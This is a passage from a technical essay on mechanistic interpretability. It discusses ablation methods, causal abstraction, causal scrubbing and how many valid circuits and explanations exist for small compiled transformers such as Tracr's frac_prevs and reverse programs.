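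*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses the same two programs to test a method that learns which edges to remove. The paper also uses zero ablation, following Conmy and colleagues, and the method recovers both circuits perfectly.

### The edge from the input to Attn 1.0

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the reference was the problem. They number layers from zero, so Tracr's MLP 1 becomes MLP 0 and its Attn 2 becomes Attn 1.0 (head 0 of layer 1). Without the two idle layers, four nodes remain: the input, MLP 0, Attn 1.0 and the output.

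Nobody disputes the chain from the input to MLP 0, then to Attn 1.0 and the output. MLP 0 marks each "x" and Attn 1.0 averages the marks. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to Attn 1.0. Conmy and colleagues include it. Miller and colleagues examined the RASP program and found that the network uses this edge only for the position of each token, which the head needs to tell earlier tokens from later ones.

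Suppose the input is x a c x and a researcher replaces the edge's value with its value on a x x x. The answers stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, because the head reads positions, not letters, from this edge, and the positions are the same on both inputs. If the researcher instead replaces the edge's value with zeros, every pair of positions gets a score of 0, and the head spreads its attention evenly over the four letters and BOS. Two of these five tokens have a mark of 1, so the answer is 2/5 at every position.

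So there are two reference circuits. The one for zero ablation includes the edge from the input to Attn 1.0, and the one for resample ablation leaves it out.

Miller and colleagues ran all three methods with resampling on both Tracr tasks and plotted ROC curves against both references. None of the methods fully recovered the circuit when measured against the zero-ablation reference, but all three recovered it perfectly when measured against the resample-ablation reference. ACDC's apparent failure was therefore at least partly the result of comparing circuits found by resampling with a reference based on zero ablation.

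Miller and colleagues also rebuilt subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to rank edges directly. Conmy and colleagues' versions had ranked nodes and then kept every edge between two important nodes. Those versions could not leave out the disputed edge, because the input and Attn 1.0 both matter for other reasons. The two methods' perfect scores therefore reflect better implementations as well as a better reference. ACDC already worked on edges, so it gives the cleaner comparison.

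This explanation is also hard to reconcile with a detail of the earlier experiment. According to their appendix, Conmy and colleagues randomised the position values in the corrupted inputs because they knew that ordinary resampling would miss the components that depend only on position. If they had done this in every run, resampling should have detected the disputed edge. Perhaps the runs with low scores did not use randomised positions, or perhaps something else lowered the scores too.

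### The same problem in the reversing program

Miller and colleagues explain only the xproportion case in detail, but the reversing program is a more extreme example. It computes the length of the list, uses the length to work out which position each token should be copied from, and then copies the tokens. In DeepMind's version:

```
length = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, true))
opp_index = length - indices - 1
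reverse = aggregate(select(indices, opp_index, ==), tokens)
```

For a list of five tokens, `length` is 5 at every position and `opp_index` is 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, whatever the tokens are. Both example inputs that Miller and colleagues give for this task are five tokens long. If a researcher swaps activations between them, the head and MLP that compute `length` and the MLP that computes `opp_index` produce the same values as before. By the resampling criterion, the first two lines of the program are therefore inert, which leaves only the route by which the last head picks up the tokens and passes them to the output.

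This probably explains why ACDC's score with corrupted inputs was much lower for reversal, at 0.200, than for xproportion. If the reference circuit includes the length computation, the scoring counts a large part of that circuit as missing. Using lists of different lengths would solve this, but randomising positions would not fully solve it, because shuffling positions leaves the length unchanged.

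Computing the length should count as part of how the network reverses a list. The resampling circuit correctly identifies what makes the outputs for different five-token lists differ, but it omits most of the mechanism.

### Six choices in one ablation

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues use to describe an ablation. The table applies these choices to `frac_prevs`, using Tracr's layer names.

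| Choice | Options | Example in `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs; query, key and value inputs; neurons; learned features | the disputed edge is a single arrow between whole components, but split by dimension it is mainly the positions that matter |
| Component type | a node, an edge, or a whole path from input to output | resampling the input node also changes what MLP 1 receives; resampling one edge does not |
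| Value | zero, mean, another input's value, noise | zeroing the disputed edge gives 2/5 everywhere; resampling it changes nothing |
| Token positions | all, or only some | zeroing MLP 1 everywhere gives 0 everywhere; zeroing it only at the last x changes only the last answer, from 1/2 to 1/4 |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | in a run on a x x x, inserting MLP 1's output from x a c x restores the answers for x a c x |
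| Set | the circuit itself, or everything outside it | replacing MLP 1 and Attn 2 should ruin the answer; replacing the rest should preserve it |

A researcher must also choose a measure for comparing the outputs. Miller and colleagues summarise seven earlier studies by these six choices, and no two studies made the same combination.

Two researchers could both report mean ablation of the disputed edge and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is necessary, because the term can refer to two different procedures. In some studies, researchers average a component's value separately at each token position. For the disputed edge, this preserves the positions exactly, so the edge looks unnecessary. Mondorf and colleagues average over all positions together in a trained model. Doing the same to the disputed edge would give every token an identical position, so attention would become uniform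 and the answers would all be 2/5, as with zero ablation. The edge would then look necessary.

The method of removal can have large effects in trained models too. One well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues obtained figures above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit by varying the kind of component removed, the replacement value and the token positions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that kept only the components identified as necessary for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest was replaced with zeros, and in 3% when it was resampled. Mondorf and colleagues found that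 zero and mean ablation picked circuits of similar size in their trained model, but often with different members.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared resampling directly with zero and mean ablation on one task and found no significant gap of this kind after correcting for multiple tests. However, circuit accuracy under zero ablation had fallen to between 0.33 and 0.51, which left little signal to compare. The paper also warns that a result being significant under only one ablation does not show that the two ablations disagree. Zero ablation made the circuit look better in one paper and worse in the other, so readers cannot correct for its effect by a fixed amount.

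### Whether the network is ambiguous

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the measure. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For xproportion, they say a researcher has to decide whether determining the positions is part of the task.

The case study supports the first claim, but the ambiguity is in the question "Which edges matter?", not in the network itself. The question leaves out what the edge's normal value is being compared with. The network's weights are fixed and it accepts only 1,364 inputs, so for any edge, input and replacement value, anyone can run the network to see whether the output changes. "Zeroing this edge changes the answer" and "swapping this edge between inputs of equal length does not" are both true, and they do not conflict.

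Describing the choice of ablation as deciding on a task can therefore mislead. The choice changes what the circuit explains, but the network still computes the same function, and Attn 2 uses the positions on every run. A resampling circuit explains why the network gives this answer instead of the one it would give to another input, while a zero-ablation circuit is closer to a list of what the network needs to answer at all. Someone debugging a network might want either kind of circuit.

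Fixing the ablation does not always leave a single correct circuit. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the answer wrong. The disputed edge is different because the two references no longer conflict once the ablation is specified.

A perfect score on a matched test is also close to circular. If the reference contains the edges that matter under resampling, and ACDC looks for edges that matter under resampling, then agreement mostly shows that the search works. This is useful because a search can fail by removing edges in a bad order or by relying on poor gradient estimates. But it does not show that resampling was the right way to find the mechanism. The program helps answer that question only if the evaluator derives the reference from it by a method other than the same ablation, as Miller and colleagues partly did when they worked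 out what the disputed edge carries.

### Zero or resample

The main argument for zero ablation is that it can detect parts that never vary. It finds the positions in `frac_prevs` without anyone having to devise a second set of inputs that would expose them. Li and Subramani's objection that zero is arbitrary is weaker for Tracr models than for trained ones. In Tracr models, the dimensions for computed variables start at zero and an idle layer adds exactly zero, so zeroing a component's output is the same as removing the component.

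Zero still carries information, though, because in the `is_x` dimension it means "this is not an x". On the input a c a, zeroing MLP 1 changes nothing because its outputs are already 0, 0, 0. Replacing them with its outputs on x a x changes the network's answers from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1/2, 2/3. A researcher who used zeros and tested only inputs without an "x" would wrongly discard MLP 1, which the network needs to detect an "x". Zeros can also put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself, such as the uniform attention that produces 2/5.

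Resampling avoids such values, at least for a single component, because each replacement is a value that the component takes on some input. It also lets researchers isolate the part of a behaviour that interests them. Miller and colleagues give the example of the name-completing circuit in GPT-2. Zero ablation is appropriate for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. To study only how the model picks the right name, Miller and colleagues recommend mean ablation, which, like resampling, preserves whatever stays constant.

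A drawback of resampling is that the circuit depends on which inputs the researcher swaps between, and omissions are easy to overlook. The output of a resampling experiment on five-token lists would not reveal that the length computation is missing. Randomising positions, as Conmy and colleagues did, brings some constant parts back, but the network then receives position values in an order that no real input has, which loses some of the realism that made resampling attractive.

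Resampling seems the better default for trained language models, where researchers usually study one narrow behaviour at a time. For a compiled model, the case for zero ablation is stronger if the aim is to recover the whole program. `prevs` explicitly depends on `indices` in the program, and a reference circuit that omits this dependence summarises it poorly. Zero ablation does not reproduce the program exactly either. In `sort_unique`, it correctly shows that the count depends on `one`, which does not appear in the code.

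Small compiled networks have few enough inputs that an evaluator could publish a separate answer key for each type of ablation, showing the effect of removing each edge under zero ablation, under resampling between inputs of equal length, and under resampling between inputs of different lengths. Each method could then be compared with the results for the ablation it uses. With these keys, ACDC would not have received its low scores, and the missing length computation would have been obvious. The evaluator would still have to specify which constants an answer must mention for methods that do not ablate anything, such as those that decompile a network into RASP.

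## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network runs a program

Ablation can show that MLP 1 matters in the `frac_prevs` network, but not that it marks each "x". To test that, a researcher can make the same change inside the network and inside the program and check whether their outputs still match. The earlier check, which changed the mark of an "a" from 0 to 1, worked this way. Such checks are based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a coarse account of a system is faithful to a detailed one. The theory also applies well beyond neural networks, and Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election, which a political scientist can analyse voter by voter or in terms of larger groups.

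### The definition

A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the others. The `frac_prevs` program is a causal model with three variables: `tokens`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. (For inputs of one length `prevs` never changes, so it can be part of the last mechanism.)

An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and switches off their usual mechanisms. The rest of the model then runs as normal.

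The network is also a causal model, with many more variables. We can treat every number in the residual stream as a variable, both before the first layer and after each of the four layers. A four-letter input with BOS in front has 5 positions, each with 14 numbers, so there are 5 × 14 × 5 = 350 variables.

An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each program variable X a group of network variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that translates the group's values into values of X. The groups may not overlap, and any network variables that belong to no group go into a leftover set, Π_⊥. Here is the natural alignment for `frac_prevs` on four-letter inputs:

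| Program variable | Its group in the network | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 24 numbers: the token dimensions at the four letters, before the first layer | the dimension that holds a 1 gives the letter |
| `is_x` | 4 numbers: the `is_x` dimension at the four letters, after MLP 1 | 0 means 0 and 1 means 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 4 numbers: the `frac_prevs` dimension at the four letters, after the last layer | the number itself, rounded |
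| none | the other 318 numbers | none |

Together, the translations form a map τ from network states to program states. They also determine a map ω from network interventions to program interventions. For instance, ω maps "set the four `is_x` dimensions to 0, 1, 1, 0" to "set `is_x` to 0, 1, 1, 0".

Let L be the network, H the program, and L_i the network under intervention i. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, call H a constructive abstraction of L if, for every i that sets one or more complete groups,

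τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

"Solve" means running the model and recording the value of every variable. On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result into the program's terms. On the right, the researcher translates the change first, then runs the program with that change. Both procedures must end in the same state.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lets π leave some values untranslated, while Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every value. The looser rule suits networks because nobody has to decide what 0.37 in the `is_x` dimension means. Geiger and colleagues also show that any alignment amounts to three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that make no difference at the higher level.

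If τ did not determine ω, two models with different causal structures could count as transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with two models of the variables X₁ and X₂. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in the other the two are unrelated. Suppose the only permitted intervention in the copying model is to set X₁, and the only one in the other model is to set both variables to the same value. If a researcher may pair these interventions freely, the models always agree, and each counts as a transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the copying model. Having τ determine ω rules out this pairing, because setting X₁ in one model must then correspond to setting X₁ in the other.

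The ban on overlapping groups is a separate requirement. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, the ban would follow whenever every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples.

### Swapping is_x between two inputs

An interchange intervention works like resample ablation. The researcher runs the model on one input, the base, but sets a chosen variable to the value it has on another input, the source.

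In one example, the base is x a c x and the source is a x x a. On the source, MLP 1 writes 0, 1, 1, 0 into the `is_x` dimension. The researcher records these values, runs the network on the base, and substitutes them for the base's own values, 1, 0, 0, 1. Attn 2 then averages the new values, and the network's output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The program passes this test because setting `is_x` to 0, 1, 1, 0 and running the remaining two lines gives the same output.

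The network also gives this answer on a x x a without any intervention, because the letters affect the answer only through `is_x`. Swapping a single mark mixes the two inputs. For example, taking only the second mark from the source gives the marks 1, 1, 0, 1, and the network and the program both output 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the two outputs agree:

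IIA = P[out(L_i) = out(H_ω(i))],

where the researcher draws i at random from a chosen set of interchange interventions. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is simply the share of inputs on which network and program agree.

IIA checks less than the full definition requires, because it uses only internal values that arise on some input, and usually only a sample of those. Sampling is less of a limitation for small networks, where it can be feasible to test every combination. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to swap one of the program's two intermediate variables, and 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. They confirmed in code that the program abstracts the network. For `frac_prevs`, every pattern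 of marks occurs on some input, and there are 37,448 combinations of an input and a pattern of the same length. A researcher could run them all and would get an IIA of 100%.

A more serious gap is that IIA compares only outputs, so a false claim about what the network stores can get a perfect score. Suppose someone claims that the `is_x` dimension stores the letters themselves and that the last step works out which of them are "x". After any swap, this program and the network both give the source's answer. But the 256 four-letter inputs produce only 16 patterns of marks, so no translation could recover the letters from the marks. For example, x a c x and x b b x both produce 1, 0, 0, 1. Geiger and colleagues recognise this problem and say the abstraction does not hold if one internal state would need two different translations. But a researcher who only swaps activations and compares answers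 never writes the translation down, and so would not notice the problem.

The false claim is also too fine-grained. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Likewise, the second answer on x a c x is 1/2 because the second letter is not an "x", and the answer would be the same if that letter were a "b" or a "c" instead of an "a".

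### What the test adds to matching outputs

Here is a program that agrees with the network on all 1,364 inputs. It marks the letters a, b and c separately, computes the fraction of each so far, and subtracts all three fractions from 1. On x a c x it correctly gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The network's dimension for the letter "a" is an obvious place to look for the program's variable `is_a`. If we take x x c x, which contains no "a", as the source and swap this variable after MLP 1, the "a" no longer counts against the total in the program, so the program's answer becomes 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. The network's answer stays at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, because no later layer reads that dimension. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs cannot reveal this difference.

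Moving the alignment elsewhere in the residual stream after MLP 1 doesn't make the program pass the test. Only the `is_x` dimension still carries information about the letters to Attn 2, but the program needs separate places for three variables. The rule against overlapping groups prevents them from sharing that dimension.

### Is not_x a different explanation?

The complement program from earlier, which marks every token that is *not* an "x", compiles to a different network. We can now ask whether this program also explains the original `frac_prevs` network.

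To align it, we translate a value v in the `is_x` dimension as 1 − v. The variable `frac_not_x` corresponds to the `frac_prevs` dimension after Attn 2, again as 1 − v, and `result` corresponds to the same dimension after MLP 2, as v. The same swap then gives:

| | Base x a c x | Source a x x a | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's `is_x` dimension | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
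| Network's answer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Program's `not_x` | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Program's `frac_not_x` | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Program's `result` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |

The complement program passes this swap and would pass every other one. The average of 1 − v is always one minus the average of v, so the relabelling cancels out.

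This can reasonably be called one explanation in two notations. Anyone who knows the alignment can translate a prediction about `is_x` into one about `not_x` and back, and no experiment on these variables will distinguish the two. Geiger and colleagues regard models related by such a reversible translation as equivalent descriptions of the same causal set-up.

Zaghw and colleagues divide a model's variables into blocks, one for each high-level variable. They prove that a reversible relabelling inside each block, or a swap of variables, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, provided that the researcher updates the alignment to match. They also prove that any other reversible change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction.

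Their example of a change that breaks one involves two binary variables. In terms of marks, suppose a network recorded whether two tokens' marks differ and whether the second token is an "x", instead of recording a mark for each token. These two values contain the same information as the two marks. But to make the first token count as "not an x", a researcher would have to copy the second value into the first, because the marks would then differ exactly when the second token is an "x". The right value depends on the state of the network, so the researcher can't just set one variable to a fixed value. Swapping 0 and 1 in the `is_x` dimension doesn't cause this problem.

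The case for two explanations depends on the subtraction. The complement program has a step that turns `frac_not_x` into `result`, and the alignment places this step at MLP 2, which is idle in this network. The layer seems to subtract only because we read the number as 1 − v before it and as v after it. Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter notion of abstraction that matches individual steps as well as variables, but it does not obviously rule out this alignment, because an idle layer read this way satisfies the equation for a subtraction.

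So `is_x` and `not_x` are the same variable under two names, but the complement program also includes an arithmetic step that no component performs. The claims "MLP 1 writes `not_x`, with 0 for true" and "MLP 2 subtracts from one" both pass the causal test, but an evaluator could reasonably accept the first and reject the second.

### The parts outside the alignment

The alignment for `frac_prevs` leaves out 318 of the 350 numbers. Some are fully inert, like the "a" dimension after MLP 1, but another, the `frac_prevs` dimension after Attn 2, carries the finished answer to the end of the network.

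Definitions of abstraction differ over whether to test these parts. Zaghw and colleagues intervene only on complete aligned groups. Beckers and Halpern's definition, read literally, also tests leftover variables. Their rule for ω translates setting a leftover variable into making no change to the program, so setting one must not affect any of the program's variables. The real source program fails this test, because setting `one` to 3 before Attn 2 changes the network's answers but not the program's. Even overwriting the finished answer after Attn 2 would make the program fail.

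That is too strict for a network to which the compiler has added its own parts. In their own example, Geiger and colleagues use only interchange interventions on the aligned variables. The source program for `frac_prevs` passes a test of this kind, but so does the trivial causal model, for which the test reduces to comparing answers. Exact transformations compose, so a coarser model that correctly abstracts an accepted program is also a faithful description of the network. A pass therefore supports an explanation's claims about its own variables, but doesn't show that the explanation includes everything the network needs.

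A researcher could also take the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant and swap them between inputs. This would expose an ignored component that carries information about the letters. Like resample ablation, it would miss constants such as `one`. Geiger and colleagues contrast such swaps with activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction and can therefore change a vector that is the same for every input.

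### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, does disturb the parts that an explanation leaves out. It also starts from a program and an alignment. For each connection that matters under the explanation, the researcher substitutes a value from another input, chosen at random from those that give the program's variable the same value. For every other connection, the substitute can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

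For instance, the researcher could run the network on x a c x and replace MLP 1's output with its output on x b b x, which has the same marks. The two outputs are identical in a compiled network but would probably differ a little in a trained one, where the substitution would test whether that difference affects the network's final output.

Causal scrubbing treats each route through the network separately. The input to `frac_prevs` reaches Attn 2 both directly and through MLP 1, and scrubbing can give these two routes values computed from different network inputs. By contrast, an ordinary interchange intervention replaces a variable's value for every later layer that reads it.

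The important difference from IIA is that nobody intervenes on the program. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the program only determines which substitutions are allowed. The researcher then compares the network's performance with its performance before the substitutions, not with the program's answer. The methods so give different results for some claims. The table applies them to `frac_prevs`. All inputs have the same length, and the interventions in the first two columns are only on aligned groups.

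| Claim about the network | Constructive abstraction | IIA, comparing outputs only | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 marks each "x" and Attn 2 averages the marks | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| MLP 1 marks everything else, and the answer is one minus the average | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| MLP 1 stores the letters, and the last step finds the "x"s | rejects | accepts | accepts |
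| Every layer carries the letters along, and the network returns them | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The answer comes straight from the letters, without MLP 1 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The claim that the network returns the letters is false, since it returns fractions. It still passes scrubbing because a variable that holds the whole input has the same value only when the input is the same. The only permitted substitute is therefore the original value, so scrubbing changes nothing, and an explanation can always pass this way by claiming that everything in the input matters.

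Scrubbing rejects the claim that bypasses MLP 1. The proposed circuit leaves out the connection through MLP 1, so the researcher may replace MLP 1's output with its output on a x x a, which changes the answer to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Abstraction and IIA do not reject the claim, but they check only that the letters determine the answer and never test the part about MLP 1.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on synthetic graphs whose correct explanation they knew. It confirmed true hypotheses and measured how wrong false ones were, though they also report limitations. A supporter could answer the absurd case by saying that no one would propose such an explanation, and that a preference for simpler ones would rule it out. That reply is fair when a researcher is checking their own hypothesis, but less reassuring for a benchmark, where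 an automated method may search for any explanation that passes.

The two approaches work well together for a compiled transformer. The program can be run, so its answers can still be compared with the network's. Replacing the connections that the explanation excludes then tests whether the explanation has left out anything that varies between inputs.

### Whether passing the test is what running a program means

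So far, causal abstraction has served as evidence that a network runs a program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the stronger claim that running a program consists in a causal abstraction relation between the system and the program. They start from the view that computational explanations are causal explanations, which show what would have happened if things had been different. A program is a causal model in this sense, and a system implements the program if the system's causes and effects have the same structure.

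Their definition adds one step to constructive abstraction. A researcher may first re-describe the system in new variables, using any reversible translation from a permitted class C, and then group those variables as before. This step was added because of trained networks. When Geiger and others trained a network to compare two pairs, they found no set of neurons that matched the program's variables directly, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space, which mixes the neurons in fixed proportions. An uncompressed Tracr network doesn't need this step because every variable already has its own dimensions, so "the network runs P" is true of it in a very strict sense under this definition.

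The account also helps interpret the probe that finds `is_x` before any layer has run. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. After MLP 1 has run, the token dimension for "x" fails the second condition, while the `is_x` dimension meets all three. The `is_x` dimension can be wrong because a researcher can set it to 1 at an "a", which makes the network miscount.

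In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that accounts like this make implementation trivial, because if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. For example, a melting ice cube passes through a series of states. If we label one of them "`is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1" and a later one "`frac_prevs` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2", then by this standard the ice cube has run the program on x a c x.

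Causal abstraction blocks this version of the argument. The labels cover only a single run, but the program also determines what would have happened if the second letter had been different, and no change we could make to the ice cube corresponds to changing that letter. David Chalmers had already answered the argument in a similar way, by requiring that a system have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation.

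But the objection applies again if C is large enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on the same comparison of pairs. The usual program checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. A different circuit stores only the first of these results and the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. It doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but this can be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when the first result equals the final answer. So the circuit implements the usual program under a suitable translation, though the translation requires an awkward kind of intervention. To make the first pair count as "different", a researcher has to fix the first result and also rewrite the rule for the final answer, so that it is "yes" exactly when the second pair differs.

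Many people would say that this circuit does not really run the usual program. The problem is quite general. A 2025 theorem shows that, with no limit on C, almost any network that gives an algorithm's answers also implements the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the permissive definition anyway. Even a contrived translation gives a researcher real control over the system, and they think it seems to miss something because of our standards for good explanations. A good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces because they use the usual program, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A translation that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions.

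This is a reasonable answer for children and language models, but it is less helpful for compiled transformers. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that it would be hard to ask for more than their definition if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, but they add that we are almost never in that position. We are in that position with the `frac_prevs` network, since anyone can list its answer to every possible input. Recompiling the program with a new letter "d" would create a somewhat new situation, but it would not help us choose between `is_x` and `not_x`, because both programs treat "d" the same way.

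## Several circuits and several algorithms for one network

`is_x` and `not_x` are competing explanations that differ only in notation. Researchers have also found networks with thousands of conflicting explanations of which parts matter or what those parts compute. Those networks learned their tasks from data. Whether a compiled network has the same problem depends on where the extra explanations come from.

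### Five kinds of multiplicity

Suppose a cautious author wrote the last line of `frac_prevs` twice and returned the larger result:

```
first = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
second = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
result = max(first, second)
```

Each `aggregate` gets its own attention head. Zeroing either head leaves every answer correct, because the other still supplies the fraction. This network has two routes to the answer. The original `frac_prevs` network has only one route, but it still has more than one explanation.

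| What multiplies | Example |
|---|---|
| Parallel paths inside the network | the two heads above |
| Subsets of components that each suffice | MLP 1 and Attn 2, with or without the idle layers |
| Readings of one subset | MLP 1 marks each "x", or marks everything else |
| Algorithms that align with the network | the three-line program, or the complement program with its subtraction |
| Places for one algorithm | `is_x` in its own dimension after MLP 1, or in the token dimension for "x" before MLP 1 |

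Parallel paths produce several sufficient subsets, but finding several doesn't prove that there are parallel paths. The subsets may differ only in unnecessary components, or the test for sufficiency may be too easy to pass.

### Two search orders

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability methods into two kinds. A "where-then-what" method first looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then works out what each part of the circuit computes. For example, someone might run ACDC on `frac_prevs`, get MLP 1 and Attn 2, and then ask what each layer does. A "what-then-where" method starts from a candidate algorithm, such as the three lines of code, then searches the activations for places that could hold the algorithm's variables and tests each place with interchange interventions.

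In either order, both steps can fail to give a unique answer, so there are four things to count. Méloux and colleagues counted all four in networks small enough to search exhaustively. These were multilayer perceptrons with two inputs, two hidden layers of a few neurons each, and one output for each logic gate they had to learn. The main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

To count circuits, they ran every subnetwork by itself and kept those that made no errors. To count readings of a circuit, they went layer by layer, listing every way to divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that made the neuron a logic gate. To work in the other order, starting from the algorithm, they listed the 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three operations deep. They then tried assigning each formula's intermediate results to neurons and kept the assignments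 with an IIA of 100%.

| Count | One XOR network | Another XOR network | Average over many networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 | 59 | 52.3 |
| Readings per circuit | 536 on average | 1,936 on average | 2,270 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of one | both of the 2 tried | 4 of 56 | 2.7 |
| Places for those algorithms | 159 in total | 12 in total | 2.8 per algorithm |

Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the where-then-what order and from 8 to 3,700 in the other. The where-then-what figures are undercounts because the researchers had to skip circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a single algorithm in a single place, and none had a single circuit with a single interpretation.

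Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Training to a lower error made little difference. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### What the XOR counts contain

Some of these thousands of explanations are more alike than one would expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of the 59 circuits in the second network. In half of them, a certain first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1), and in the other half it computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). Both fit because the neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1. Treating activations above about 0 as 1 gives NAND, and raising the threshold to 0.32 gives NOR. The neuron could also be described as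 roughly counting how many inputs are 1. NAND and NOR then look like partial descriptions of the same behavior, and they are alternatives only because the search allowed each variable just two values.

The four formulas that fit this network also come in pairs. The first two are "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none". The second uses the same neurons as the first with 0 and 1 exchanged, just as `not_x` uses the dimension of `is_x`. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* counts two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, so by that principle this pair would probably count as one interpretation. The other two formulas compute XOR and then combine it with a condition that XOR already implies.

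Ambiguity remains after this pruning. In the simplest formula, either of two neurons can stand for "at least one input is 1" with perfect IIA, and these choices differ by more than relabelling because they use different neurons.

Zero circuit error is also a weak requirement in this setting. There are only 16 logic gates with two inputs, so a subnetwork that computed one of them at random would match XOR one time in 16. `frac_prevs` has to give the right fraction at every position on 1,364 inputs, so fewer wrong circuits should pass by chance.

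### The same count for frac_prevs

The `frac_prevs` network has four layers, so we can enumerate all 16 possible sets of layers by hand. If we treat each set as a circuit and zero the layers it leaves out, 4 of the 16 give the right answer on every input: MLP 1 and Attn 2 alone, those two plus Attn 1, those two plus MLP 2, and the whole network.

Counting connections instead gives a more alarming number. The input, the four layers and the output have 15 forward connections between them. Four are necessary: from the input to MLP 1, from the input to Attn 2, from MLP 1 to Attn 2, and from Attn 2 to the output. The other 11 can each stay or go, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 circuits have zero error. But every one of them contains the same four connections, and the rest is padding. (If we resample between inputs of equal length instead, the connection from the input to Attn 2 also becomes optional.)

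The compiler removes one large source of multiplicity by assigning each step of this program to one component and connecting that component to little else. It also removes the ambiguity about boundaries, because `is_x` is always exactly 0 or 1 and there are no intermediate activations to assign to one side or the other.

Training can push a network the other way. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 53. They can do this by rotating points around a circle, and any one of 26 frequencies is enough. Under weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, the networks kept adding frequencies long after they had mastered the task, until they used nearly all 26. Spreading the work over many equivalent routes reduces the total size of the weights, which Tracr does not optimise.

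Sparse weights alone do not guarantee a unique circuit. The program with two `aggregate` lines also compiles to sparse weights, but it has two routes. An evaluator therefore needs to check each program for duplicated work before assuming that its circuit is unique.

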